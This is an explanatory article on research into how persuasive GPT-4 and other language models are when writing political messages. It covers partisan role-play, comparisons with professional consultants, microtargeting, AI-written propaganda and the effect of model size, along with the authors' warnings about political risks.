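# How Manos Tsakiris and coauthors framed the political risks of persuasive language models, and how the work was received

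## What did Tsakiris and his coauthors test, and what did they find?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system, trained on large amounts of text, that writes prose in response to instructions. Much political campaigning consists of short prose, such as emails, social media posts and scripts for canvassers, and in late 2022 social scientists began to measure whether prose written by LLMs changes readers' political opinions. They used a method from research on human-written appeals. Researchers randomly assign some people to read a message and others not to, then ask everyone to rate their support for a position, typically from 0 to 100. The message's persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings, usually a few points.

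In late 2023, Kobi Hackenburg, Lujain Ibrahim, Ben Tappin and Manos Tsakiris ran an experiment comparing the persuasiveness of GPT-4 with that of professional political consultants. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, was then among the most capable available and is now several generations old. The researchers posted a preprint that December. The peer-reviewed article, *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, appeared online in *AI & Society* in July 2025 and in the journal's January 2026 issue.

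Hackenburg and Ibrahim, both of the Oxford Internet Institute, conceived the study, collected and analysed the data and wrote the text. Tappin and Tsakiris worked on the methodology and revised the drafts, and Tsakiris obtained the funding. Tsakiris is a psychologist, neuroscientist and professor at Royal Holloway, University of London. He studies how bodily states and feelings influence self-awareness and political behaviour, according to Royal Holloway's *Professor Manos Tsakiris*. Since 2021 he has directed the Centre for the Politics of Feelings, an interdisciplinary research centre in London.

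Tsakiris and his coauthors saw a gap in how LLMs had been compared with human writers. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023) had found LLMs about as persuasive as people. But the human writers were lay people recruited online, and Bai and Voelkel's team conceded that experts might do better. A party that already employs good writers gains little from an LLM that only matches amateurs.

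Hackenburg and colleagues also wanted to know whether an LLM is more persuasive when it poses as a supporter of a political party. Influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway a public while hiding who is behind them, often use accounts that pose as members of the group they address. Social psychology offers two reasons to expect this to work: people are easier to persuade when the speaker seems similar to them, and arguments tend to do better when they appeal to values that the reader's own party holds. In what Hackenburg and colleagues call partisan role-play, an LLM is told to argue in the language and beliefs of a Democrat or a Republican without naming the party. Role-play is aligned when the assumed party is the reader's own and misaligned when it is the other one.

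### The design

The participants were 4,955 US adults from the online survey platforms Prolific and Lucid, all either Republicans (2,501) or Democrats (2,454). Each participant was randomly assigned to one of nine groups. A control group answered the questions without reading any messages. The other eight groups each had a different combination of author type (consultants, plain GPT-4, GPT-4 as a Democrat, or GPT-4 as a Republican) and direction of argument ("for" or "against"). Participants in these groups read three messages, one per issue, all with their group's author type and direction.

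Each message argued for or against one of three claims: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are for the most part rigged, or that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. The "for" position leans left on vaccine mandates but right on elections and deportations, and the "against" positions lean the opposite way. Averages of the "for" or "against" messages across the three issues therefore combine left-leaning and right-leaning arguments.

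For role-play, Tsakiris and his coauthors gave GPT-4 a standing instruction to assume the language and beliefs of a "partisan American Democrat" or "partisan American Republican". It had to defend the assigned position even where that party would normally reject it, choose arguments that such a partisan would find persuasive, leave out party cues and pass as human. This produced some odd messages, such as a Democrat's case that American elections are rigged. Plain GPT-4 received only the instruction to pass as human. Both versions then got the same request for an argument of around 187 words, the average length of the messages the consultants had already written.

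The eight consultants all had experience in political messaging strategy. Most of those whom the authors approached would write only anonymously. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the consultants' prompt as identical to the one for plain GPT-4, though the wordings in the paper differ slightly. The consultants were to try their best to write a persuasive "message" of less than 200 words, and GPT-4 was to write an "argument" of a set length. That difference probably had little effect on the results.

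After each message, participants answered four questions on scales from 0 to 100. On vaccine mandates, for example, they rated their agreement with three statements: that mandates are a good response to pandemics, that enforcing them is a bad idea, and that enforcing them has good consequences. They also rated how far they supported or opposed mandates. The authors compared average support between groups. They had pre-registered most of these comparisons, publicly recording them before collecting the data so that they could not choose the analysis to fit the result.

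On the paper's scale, higher scores are always closer to the "for" position, so a "for" message succeeds by raising the score and an "against" message by lowering it. In a comparison of two kinds of "against" message, a negative figure therefore means that the first kind was more persuasive.

### Role-play made little difference

Across the three issues, aligned role-play did 1.23 points better than plain GPT-4 when the messages argued for a position (P = 0.258). The P-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two kinds of message were equally persuasive, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. For "against" messages the difference was +1.28 points (P = 0.244), which in this direction means role-play did slightly worse. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero.

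A gap of 1.23 points with a P-value of 0.258 implies a standard error of about 1.1 points and a 95% interval from roughly −0.9 to 3.4. The data fit either a three-point benefit from role-play or a small penalty, so they don't show that role-play adds nothing.

It also made little difference overall whether GPT-4 imitated the reader's own party or the opposing one. Aligned messages were more persuasive than misaligned ones by 1.71 points in the "for" direction (P = 0.112) and by 0.58 in the "against" direction (P = 0.600). On individual issues, though, alignment helped by 4.26 points when the messages argued that elections are rigged and by 3.69 when they argued against vaccine mandates (P below 0.001 for both). Both results also pass the stricter threshold of 0.008, which the authors applied because running six issue-level tests for each question makes a chance finding more likely.

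Aligned role-play had one nominally significant advantage over plain GPT-4, a lead of 2.55 points on the claim that elections are rigged (P = 0.024), but this result misses the stricter threshold. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the effect was similar in size for messages arguing that elections are not rigged (2.44, P = 0.086), though by their own sign convention the role-played messages did worse in that case.

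GPT-4 may not have impersonated partisans convincingly. The supplement to *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* includes readers' guesses about the author's party. When GPT-4 wrote as a Democrat, 51.1% of readers thought the author was a Democrat, compared with 44.8% when it had no assigned role. For the Republican role, the figures were 41.6% and 35.4%. The instruction therefore shifted readers' impressions by about six percentage points. The authors suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what partisans believe, or that its training had reduced each party's range of opinion to a stereotype that real partisans found off-putting. Their ban on party cues is another possible explanation. They imposed it because earlier research had found such cues persuasive in themselves. The ban meant that the experiment tested a mild form of impersonation, and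 the authors acknowledge that a real influence operation could use these cues.

### GPT-4 against the consultants

The comparison with professional consultants came out differently. Aligned role-play beat the consultants by 4.24 points in the "for" direction (P < 0.001). Its lead in the "against" direction was small and could easily be chance (coefficient −1.08, P = 0.325). Plain GPT-4 beat the consultants in both directions, by 3.01 points "for" (P = 0.006) and 2.35 points "against" (coefficient −2.35, P = 0.032). Tsakiris and his coauthors had not pre-registered the comparison with plain GPT-4, although it is the fairer of the two. The aligned messages were written in the idiom of the reader's known party, whereas the consultants wrote for "a reader" they knew nothing about.

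Each of these overall figures is the plain average of three issue-level figures, and the averages don't show the main pattern. The table reverses the signs for "against" messages, so a positive number always means the first-named author was more persuasive.

| Position argued | Lean | Aligned role-play vs consultants | Plain GPT-4 vs consultants | Aligned role-play vs plain GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
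| Elections are rigged | Right | +6.69 (P < 0.001) | +4.14 (P = 0.002) | +2.55 (P = 0.024) |
| Deportations are a good solution | Right | +4.88 (P < 0.001) | +3.39 (P = 0.02) | +1.48 (P = 0.307) |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | Right | +5.94 (P < 0.001) | +6.27 (P < 0.001) | −0.33 (P = 0.841) |
| Elections are not rigged | Left | −1.58 (P = 0.118) | +0.86 (P = 0.406) | −2.44 (P = 0.086) |
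| Deportations are not a good solution | Left | −1.13 (P = 0.181) | −0.07 (P = 0.948) | −1.06 (P = 0.294) |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | Left | +1.15 (P = 0.487) | +1.49 (P = 0.354) | −0.34 (P = 0.835) |

GPT-4 clearly beat the consultants only on right-leaning messages. Averaging the results by political lean shows this better than the paper's split into "for" and "against". Aligned role-play led by about 5.8 points on the three right-leaning positions and trailed by about half a point on the three left-leaning ones. Plain GPT-4 led by about 4.6 points on the right-leaning positions and 0.8 on the left-leaning ones. The overall "for" result looks strong and the overall "against" result looks weak largely because two of the "for" positions lean right, compared with one of the "against" positions.

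All eight consultants were Democrats. Hackenburg and colleagues had trouble recruiting conservative consultants, so on half of the positions the human benchmark came from consultants arguing for something they probably did not believe.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared message lengths and found no sign that the consultants had put less work into the right-leaning messages. Those averaged 184 words and the consultants' left-leaning messages 188, while GPT-4's averages were between 171 and 174. Length is weak evidence of quality, though, because a writer can produce 184 words without much conviction. Bai and colleagues had promised their lay writers $100 for the most persuasive message, but Hackenburg and colleagues mention no such prize for the consultants. They also concede that the consultants may have tried just as hard but been worse at arguing against their own beliefs. Only a test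 with Republican consultants could settle that.

According to the supplement, aligned role-play beat the consultants among Democratic readers by 12.99 points on the claim that elections are rigged, by 8.43 on deportations and by 7.44 on opposition to vaccine mandates. Since the sample divides almost evenly between the parties, the overall leads in the table imply leads of only about 0.4, 1.3 and 4.4 points among Republicans. These Republican figures are rough estimates that the authors do not report. If they are about right, then on elections the consultants did nearly as well as GPT-4 with Republicans, and struggled mainly to persuade fellow Democrats of a claim that Democrats mostly reject. Role-play beat plain GPT-4 by 3.71 points among the same Democratic readers, so most of GPT-4's advantage on elections did not come from role-play.

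The authors offer other reasons why the professionals might have underperformed. Consultants usually produce slogans, speeches or debate rebuttals, so a message of 8 to 12 sentences may be an unfamiliar format. They may also work in teams and spend weeks or months on a text. These doubts are sensible, but they apply equally to left-leaning and right-leaning messages, so they cannot explain why GPT-4 outperformed the consultants only on right-leaning ones. They matter more for the left-leaning messages, where GPT-4 and the consultants performed about equally, and where the consultants might have done better with colleagues, more time and a familiar format. But GPT-4 had no second draft either, and the authors point out that a determined campaign could generate, test and revise its messages over many rounds.

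Setting aside the right-leaning messages, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as Democratic professionals writing for their own side. Hackenburg and colleagues call this notable in itself, and it is the better-supported part of their claim about experts. Readers could not tell the two kinds of author apart. When asked who had probably written the messages, 27.1% of those who had read plain GPT-4 chose an AI language model, as did 25.0% of those who had read only the consultants.

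### Eighteen messages

The experiment had many readers but only 72 messages. The consultants wrote 18, three for each of the six positions. GPT-4 wrote 18 in its plain form and 18 in each of its two partisan roles. The paper gives the total as 81, a figure that counts nine messages for each of the nine groups, even though the control group read none. This error doesn't affect the results.

The small number of texts limits how far the results generalize. With three texts per position, one unusually good or bad text can shift an average, and recruiting more readers does not help, because they all read the same three texts. By comparison, Bai and colleagues used 50 messages from each kind of author in their first experiment, all on a single issue.

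A worked example gives an idea of the size of the problem. It is an illustration, not a reanalysis. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, estimated that the persuasive effects of individual LLM messages vary with a standard deviation of 3.42 points. Suppose that the messages of 2023 varied as much. The 3.01-point lead of plain GPT-4 in the "for" direction compares nine messages with nine others, so the choice of messages alone contributes a standard error of

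3.42 × √(1/9 + 1/9) ≈ 1.6 points.

The lead is then less than two standard errors, the usual minimum for treating a difference as real. Sampling the participants adds another error of about 1.1 points, judging by the published P-value. The combined standard error is about 1.9 points, which makes the lead one and a half standard errors.

The standard deviation of 3.42 points may be too high for GPT-4's messages, which probably varied less. It comes from 24 models, some so weak that they barely wrote coherent prose. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the same lead would be about two standard errors, which is borderline. The 4.24-point lead of aligned role-play, based on 18 GPT-4 messages (nine in each partisan role), is more robust because it stays above two standard errors even with a standard deviation of 3.42.

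The published analysis does not appear to allow for any of this. Hackenburg and colleagues describe statistical models with a term for differences between participants, but mention no such term for differences between messages. When they calculated the sample size in advance, they likewise gave each simulated participant a separate baseline but did nothing similar for messages. If the final models followed that description, the P-values apply to whether these particular GPT-4 messages beat these particular 18, and are too low for the broader question of whether GPT-4 beats consultants. The paper's project repository contains the raw data, the messages and the analysis notebooks, so other researchers can refit the models with a term for messages and see which of the leads remain.

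## What political risks did the authors draw from the results?

Hackenburg and colleagues discuss three political risks: that LLMs will covertly impersonate voters, that established parties will start using them for persuasion, and that readers will lose trust in written text. The experiment supports some of these worries much more strongly than others, and the authors word them cautiously. In the abstract, they write only that the results "potentially portend" widespread adoption by campaigns.

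### Covert impersonation

The authors open with the 2016 US presidential election, when the Russian-backed Internet Research Agency ran thousands of bots that posed as liberal American voters. The authors say the aim was to discourage other liberals from supporting Hillary Clinton. Earlier researchers had warned that LLMs could produce such content on a much larger scale, but nobody had measured how much the impersonation itself persuades. Scholars of influence operations had mostly listed the identities that fake accounts adopted and analysed their posts, and they still disagreed about whether such operations worked.

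The experiment tests one part of this worry, the effect of partisan role-play. On average role-play added little, which the authors call "contrary to popular concern". This is less reassuring about influence operations in general, because GPT-4 was persuasive without role-play and an operator loses little by leaving it out. Each participant also read only one message per issue, so the experiment can't show what happens when thousands of accounts repeat the same argument. The authors took the point about scale from earlier work and did not test it.

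Influence operations may also aim to seem authentic to their target audience, a goal that Hackenburg and colleagues mention but leave to future research. Their supplement contains a relevant result that they do not discuss. When GPT-4 wrote as a Democrat, 18.8% of readers thought an AI had written the messages, compared with 27.1% for plain GPT-4 and 25.0% for the consultants. Each figure comes from roughly 1,100 readers, so chance differences between readers are unlikely to explain the gap. The Republican role made little difference (25.3%). Role-play may therefore help an operation go unnoticed even where it doesn't help it persuade, although GPT-4 wrote only 18 messages as a Democrat, and the quirks of a few texts could explain the result.

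The Internet Research Agency wanted to change how people voted, or whether they voted, whereas the survey measured opinions on issues. Later research by Tsakiris gives a reason to distinguish between these. According to Royal Holloway's *Study reveals how we feel political emotions in our bodies* (2026), he and Andrea Vik asked nearly 1,000 people to map where in their bodies they felt political emotions such as anger and hope. People with stronger and more widespread sensations were more likely to vote, protest and sign petitions. Tsakiris said these emotions drive democratic engagement, though a correlation alone can't establish that, and his comments did not concern AI. If he is right, a message could leave people's stated opinions unchanged and still affect whether they vote.

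### Adoption by established parties

Citing work from 2021, Hackenburg and colleagues write that the main users of automated AI tools had been fringe or extremist groups, which may lack access to communication experts. They argue that mainstream campaigns may adopt LLMs widely if the models match or beat expert consultants.

The warning depends on whether the comparison was fair to the consultants, who may have lacked their usual format, colleagues and time. The authors call this question a priority for future research.

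Even if GPT-4 did match the consultants, parties would not necessarily switch to it. In their introduction, the authors imagine LLMs displacing experts by being more persuasive, but GPT-4's clear lead was confined to right-leaning messages. A Republican campaign would normally hire Republican consultants, whom the experiment did not include. A Democratic campaign would learn that GPT-4 is about as good as the people it already employs, which is not in itself a reason to replace them.

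The missing reason is presumably that an LLM is cheaper and faster. This is plausible, since the researchers had to recruit eight consultants to get 18 messages, while GPT-4 produced 54 from a few sentences of instructions. But the researchers don't estimate the costs. The phrase "quickly, cheaply, and at massive scale", which fits this argument well, comes from Bai and colleagues.

Parity with consultants is already a large gain for a group that has none. A small campaign, an activist organisation or a foreign influence operation could get messages of roughly professional quality without hiring anyone. The results therefore support a warning about wider access to expertise more directly than a warning about established parties.

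### Suspicion of all text

The third warning comes from a question at the end of the survey about who had probably written the messages participants read. Hackenburg and colleagues report that more than 22% of participants who read AI-generated messages chose an AI language model. That figure matches the average for the two partisan roles, and including plain GPT-4 raises it to nearly 24%. They compare their reported figure with 5% in the experiments by Bai's team and about 15% in a study that Hackenburg and Helen Margetts ran in mid-2023.

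The authors conclude from the increase that people who can't tell human from AI writing have become suspicious of all text. They reject the idea that people were learning to recognise AI writing, because 25.0% of participants who had read only the consultants' messages also chose AI. If readers could detect AI text, they would have suspected the consultants less. Data from Bai and colleagues fit the claim that readers can't tell the difference. In 2022, 5.6% of their participants suspected AI after reading LLM messages and 5.3% after reading human ones.

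The size of the increase is much less certain. Hackenburg and colleagues write that Bai's team used the same question, but the published answer options differ. Participants in the earlier study could choose "an adult person", an obvious answer for ordinary prose. The later questionnaire, as printed in the supplement, offered a student, professor, activist, AI language model, journalist, politician or policy expert. The main text mentions eight options, including "an average person", so it is unclear which list participants saw. If the list had no such default, more people would have picked AI for that reason alone, and random guessing among seven options would produce that answer 14% of the time. Suspicion may well have grown, since Bai's team collected their data in November and December 2022, around the release of ChatGPT, but these figures can't show by how much. This problem doesn't affect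 the comparison between human and AI messages within the later experiment.

Readers can also suspect that an AI wrote a text without distrusting it. The survey did not ask about trust, and the authors do not report whether suspicious readers were harder to persuade. For the claim that awareness of AI can erode social trust, they cite *On the realness of people who do not exist* (Tucciarelli, Vehar and colleagues, 2022), a study from Tsakiris's laboratory. It concerned artificial faces made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces images, another tries to tell them from real photographs, and both improve by competing.

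In their first experiment, Tucciarelli and colleagues showed people 100 faces, half of them artificial, and asked which were real. Participants were more likely to judge an artificial face real than a genuine one, but the researchers had selected the most realistic-looking images of each kind. In a later experiment with unselected images, people recognised artificial faces more easily when they had obvious flaws.

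The evidence about trust comes from another experiment, with two groups of 116 people. Participants saw a face, then a dense cloud of letters and an estimate of how many there were, supposedly made by the person pictured. They then gave their own estimate. The researchers told one group at the start that some of the faces were artificial, and that group's estimates were further from the suggested numbers on average (P = 0.016). Knowing about artificial faces seems to have made people rely less on faces in general. The authors interpreted the 25% figure similarly, suggesting that awareness of AI makes people doubt human authors too.

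The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the informed person would have relied less on the faces about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The informed group had also read that people use such images maliciously, for example in fake social media profiles that could influence politics, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing about artificial faces from the effect of a warning about them. Copying a stranger's guess at a number of letters is also a weak proxy for trusting a newspaper or a campaign email.

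Tsakiris went further in Royal Holloway's *People’s trust of ‘fake faces’* (2022), a press release from a year before the preprint on GPT-4. He said that people's trust in any information is "drastically reduced" once they realise that AI images are around, which is a stronger claim than his data allow. He also said, more cautiously, that teaching people about these technologies may make them less gullible but also less trusting in general. If so, campaigns to raise awareness of AI text could also make people less trusting, at least while readers can't tell which texts to doubt.

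In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, the researcher Felix Simon also puts more weight on trust than on persuasion. He thinks AI is unlikely to significantly shape election results in the near future but could steadily erode trust in institutions. His concern is broader than that of Hackenburg's team, and guesses about who wrote three short messages provide little evidence for or against it.

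### The claim that elections are rigged

One of the six positions Hackenburg and colleagues tested, that US elections are for the most part rigged, is a familiar piece of misinformation. Role-playing GPT-4 had its largest lead over the consultants on this position, at 6.69 points overall and 12.99 among Democrats. But the researchers did not set out to study misinformation. They did not compare true messages with false ones, and they report no fact-checking of the messages.

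In the supplement, Democrats who read no messages rated their agreement with the claim at about 20 out of 100 on average. Those who read arguments GPT-4 wrote in the role of a Democrat averaged about 35. Given the 13-point lead, those who read the consultants' messages must have averaged about 22. GPT-4 therefore moved Democrats by about 15 points, far more than is usual for a short text, while the consultants hardly moved them. The average Democrat still leaned against the claim after reading GPT-4's messages.

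The score measures more than belief. One of the four questions asked whether claiming that elections are rigged "leads to positive outcomes", and a person could change their answer to that without changing their mind about the elections. Participants also answered straight after reading, so the results don't show whether the change lasted.

In 2023, GPT-4 would write an effective case for a false political claim on request. Even without role-play, it beat the consultants on this position. This doesn't show that falsehood made its messages more persuasive. Democrats started near the bottom of the scale, so they had much more room to move towards the claim than away from it, and the consultants were arguing against what they probably believed. A message can also reach a false conclusion from true statements, for example about gerrymandering or campaign donations. Testing whether falsehood helps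 an LLM persuade would require comparing accurate and inaccurate messages for the same position.

### Effects outside a survey

Hackenburg and colleagues think real campaigns could achieve larger effects than their experiment did. Campaigns could use the party cues that the experiment banned, test messages repeatedly, and choose less polarized issues. The authors picked divisive issues because influence operations often target them. On such issues, many people already hold a position near one end of the scale, which limits how far a message can move them. For example, an argument that elections are fair could lower the scores of Democrats who began at 20 on the elections scale by 20 points at most.

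All three considerations point towards larger effects, but the survey setting probably inflated the results. The researchers excluded people who failed two attention checks, one of which was an instruction to pick "on-line sources only" hidden in a long question about news habits. The rest had to answer questions about the message they saw, whereas most people who come across a political post or email can ignore it. If a message moves its readers by five points but only one in ten recipients reads it, the average effect across recipients is half a point. Participants also saw only one side of each issue, while voters in a campaign hear from both sides.

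In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay call current concerns about the danger to elections "overblown in light of the available evidence". The experiment is compatible with that judgement, because an LLM can write as well as a consultant even if neither changes many votes.

Hackenburg and colleagues mainly recommend more research with human participants. They cite a 2023 finding by Weidinger and colleagues that only 9.1% of evaluations of the ethical and social risks of LLMs examined how people interact with the models. They argue that evaluators should borrow methods from behavioural psychology and human–computer interaction, because the harm an LLM can do depends partly on how people respond to it. For example, only a test on readers could show how small the advantage of role-play was, since social psychology gave reasons to expect a clear one. They also call for studies of more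 issues, many different prompts, and both proprietary and open-source models. They hope such evaluations will inform "sensible policies and interventions", but they propose no specific rules for AI companies or campaigns.

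## Do other studies of single written messages agree?

Other studies mostly agree. Experiments with short texts have found that LLMs change political opinions about as much as human writers do, and that tailoring a text to its reader adds little. These experiments give much less support to the idea that LLMs write better than experts, because hardly any of them compared the two.

### Amateurs and propagandists

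Bai and colleagues ran three experiments in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the predecessors of GPT-4. Participants rated their support for a policy before and after reading one message. Compared with a text on an irrelevant subject, LLM messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.62 points and for an assault weapons ban by 1.81. Messages by lay writers raised support by 3.36 and 2.35 points, respectively. In the third experiment, which had no human-written messages, LLM messages raised support by an average of 3.15 points across four policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave.

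The LLM led the lay writers by 0.26 points on smoking (95% interval for its lead, −1.60 to 2.12) and trailed them by 0.52 on assault weapons (−1.74 to 0.70). These intervals are narrow enough to be evidence that the two performed almost equally, since a lead of much more than two points for either side would not fit the data.

In the smoking experiment, only people who already supported the ban could write for it, so the closest comparison is with the consultants' left-leaning messages. There, GPT-4 and the humans again did about equally well. It is a little odd that GPT-3 tied with amateurs and GPT-4 with professionals. Either professional skill adds little to a text of about 200 words, or GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 by about as much as professionals improve on amateurs. Neither experiment included both amateurs and professionals, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

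Bai's team thought LLMs could help citizens who struggle to express their political views persuasively, or save campaign staff time on speeches and canvassing scripts. They also thought LLMs could impersonate large numbers of people, for example in letters to elected officials. This could give politicians a false picture of what the public wants without persuading any voters. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test whether LLM-written misinformation persuades people, though they thought it very likely that LLMs could now produce it.

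Goldstein, Chao and colleagues came closer to testing this in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably backed by Iran or Russia. They then had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic, giving it a sentence or two with the original's main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as models of style. In December 2021, 8,221 US adults each read articles on two of the topics and said how far they agreed with the main claims of all six. Several of the claims were false or debatable, such as that the US had faked reports of a Syrian chemical attack.

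Among people who had not read an article on the topic, 24.4% agreed with its claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. These increases of about 20 points can't be compared directly with the much smaller figures that Bai's team found, because they are changes in the share of people who agree, while Bai's team measured average movement along a scale. Some of the claims were also obscure, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. People probably believe an article more readily when they have never thought about its subject.

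A few bad articles explain most of GPT-3's shortfall. Two of the 18 did not make the intended claim, and without them agreement rose to 45.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the rate for the originals. When a fluent English speaker edited the prompts, agreement was 46.4%. When the researchers also kept only the best-performing article on each topic, it was 52.7%, higher than for the originals. This figure is probably too high because they selected articles by readers' responses, so articles that did well by luck were more likely to be chosen.

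Bai and colleagues tried a more realistic kind of selection, asking people to pick the most promising of five LLM messages before anyone knew how readers would respond. The chosen messages did 0.94 points better than unselected ones (95% interval −0.01 to 1.88). This suggests that a campaign gains perhaps a point by choosing messages by judgment. It might gain more by testing them on readers.

The propaganda was also an undemanding benchmark, as Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge, since only 38.7% of readers found the originals trustworthy. But real operations publish material of this quality, and at least one has switched to an LLM. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. Until September 2023 it copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite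 them with a political slant. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, and a survey experiment found the new articles as persuasive as the old ones. The site's operators may have changed other things at the same time, so the model may not account for the whole increase. Still, the operation seems to have gained volume and a wider choice of topics, but not persuasiveness.

### Tailoring a message to its reader

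Microtargeting means tailoring a message to what the sender knows about the individual reader. It resembles partisan role-play, except that the researchers tell the model whom to address rather than whom to imitate. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) treats the small benefit of role-play in the consultant experiment as a reason to expect less from microtargeting.

The most direct test came from one of the same researchers. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, such as age, occupation, religion and party. For most participants, GPT-4 then wrote a message on the spot using one to nine of these facts. Some people received a message tailored to incorrect facts about them, others received an untailored message, and a control group read nothing.

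Correctly tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points and untailored ones by 6.20 (P = 0.226 for the difference). On two of the four issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, tailored messages did significantly worse. Each additional fact given to GPT-4 added only an estimated 0.13 points (P = 0.20). Unlike the role-play result, this result doesn't depend on a handful of texts, because GPT-4 wrote thousands of different messages.

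Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge groups or stereotype them, the two causes already proposed for role-play. They add a simpler possibility, that the best argument for a policy is much the same for every reader.

Messages tailored to the wrong facts partly test whether GPT-4's assumptions about its readers were accurate. They moved opinion by 3.12 points, 1.71 fewer than correctly tailored ones, though that gap could be chance (P = 0.152). On NATO, correctly tailored messages moved opinion by 5.62 points and wrongly tailored ones by 0.96 (P < 0.001), so GPT-4's assumptions can't have been completely wrong. They may have been roughly right, and using them may still have made the message worse. That would fit either stereotyping or the simpler explanation.

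Teeny and Matz, who study personalized persuasion, replied that the result was not conclusive. According to Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Teeny and Matz argued that GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough, and that rich psychological information would have worked better than "simple sociodemographics". They had evidence for this from their own study with colleagues, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024). With 1,788 participants, it found that ChatGPT messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were more influential than non-personalized ones.

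Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that better models or methods might find a benefit, and pointed out that their paper had said so. But they called the claim about demographics "puzzling", because decades of research show that party, age and race shape political attitudes. Campaigns also have this information about voters, but rarely have personality profiles. This seems the stronger argument for ordinary campaigns, though it is weaker for a company that can infer personality from what people do online.

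Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, did find that people rated political ads as more persuasive the better the ads matched their personality. The researchers had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite real political Facebook ads to suit people either high or low in the personality trait of openness to experience. About 800 British participants rated the ads from each model. The effect was significant for ChatGPT (P < 0.001) and just missed significance for GPT-3 (P = 0.057). It was small for both models, less than half the size the researchers found for the original ads.

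These participants rated how persuasive an ad seemed, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Simchon and colleagues defend the measure by citing a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. With a correlation of that size, many people could still rate an ad that suits them highly without being persuaded by it. This study and Hackenburg and Margetts's differ in both the kind of tailoring and the outcome measured, so they may contradict each other less than they seem to. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, a later review, proposes classifying studies by such design choices, including the personal information they use.

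The results of an independent experiment with GPT-4 agreed with those of Hackenburg and Margetts. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reported two studies from May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in a generic message, a message customized to their background and political views, or a short conversation. Most approaches moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points, and customization was not clearly better than the generic message. According to Argyle and colleagues, the studies were large enough to detect a difference of about two points.

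Both teams could have missed a smaller benefit. Hackenburg and Margetts' P-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.8 points for the effect of tailoring. Far more data exist for conversations, where *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) puts the average benefit of personalization at 0.43 points. If the benefit for single messages is similar, neither experiment could have detected it reliably.

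### Does a larger model write more persuasively?

One worry was that GPT-4's successors would persuade far better. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2024 by comparing 24 models of very different sizes. Size is usually measured by the number of parameters, the internal values that are adjusted during training. Twenty-two of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose developers have not published their sizes. Each model wrote 30 messages, and 25,982 Americans took part.

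A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. The effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, which makes the gain from doubling a model's size

1.26 × ln 2 ≈ 0.87 points.

Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters adds this much, and so does going from 150 to 300 billion, which takes about 20 times as many new parameters. The researchers call this diminishing returns. One model with only 7 billion parameters was about as persuasive as the two commercial ones. A group that wants an LLM to write propaganda therefore doesn't need the most advanced systems, which supports the warning about wider access to expertise.

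The curve that fitted the data best flattens even faster. It implies that a model ten times larger than the assumed size of GPT-4-Turbo would gain less than one point, compared with 2.9 points under the logarithmic formula. Extrapolating so far beyond the data is risky, and the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. Some curves that fit less well would allow a gain of up to five points.

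The researchers checked whether each message was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Small models often failed, and models that averaged two or fewer of these three criteria did not persuade at all. The two commercial models met all three every time. Once the researchers adjusted for these scores, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. Larger models may therefore have persuaded better mainly because they did what they were asked. This would probably explain the flattening, since a model that already meets all three criteria every time cannot improve on them. The researchers warn that the scores could also stand in for some other quality that they didn't measure.

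None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human benchmark. The benchmark was only ten messages, one per issue, which researchers had written for an earlier study and found to be persuasive. Ten messages are too few to show much about human writers in general, whatever the statistical method. When estimating the effect of model size, the analysis did allow for differences between individual LLM messages, unlike the published analysis of the consultant experiment.

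### Newer models

All the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) make the same criticism of the model-size study in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They found that newer models beat campaign advertisements, but they tested the models in conversation, not with single messages. Developers have also changed more than size since then, so a result about size can't show that single messages have stopped getting more persuasive.

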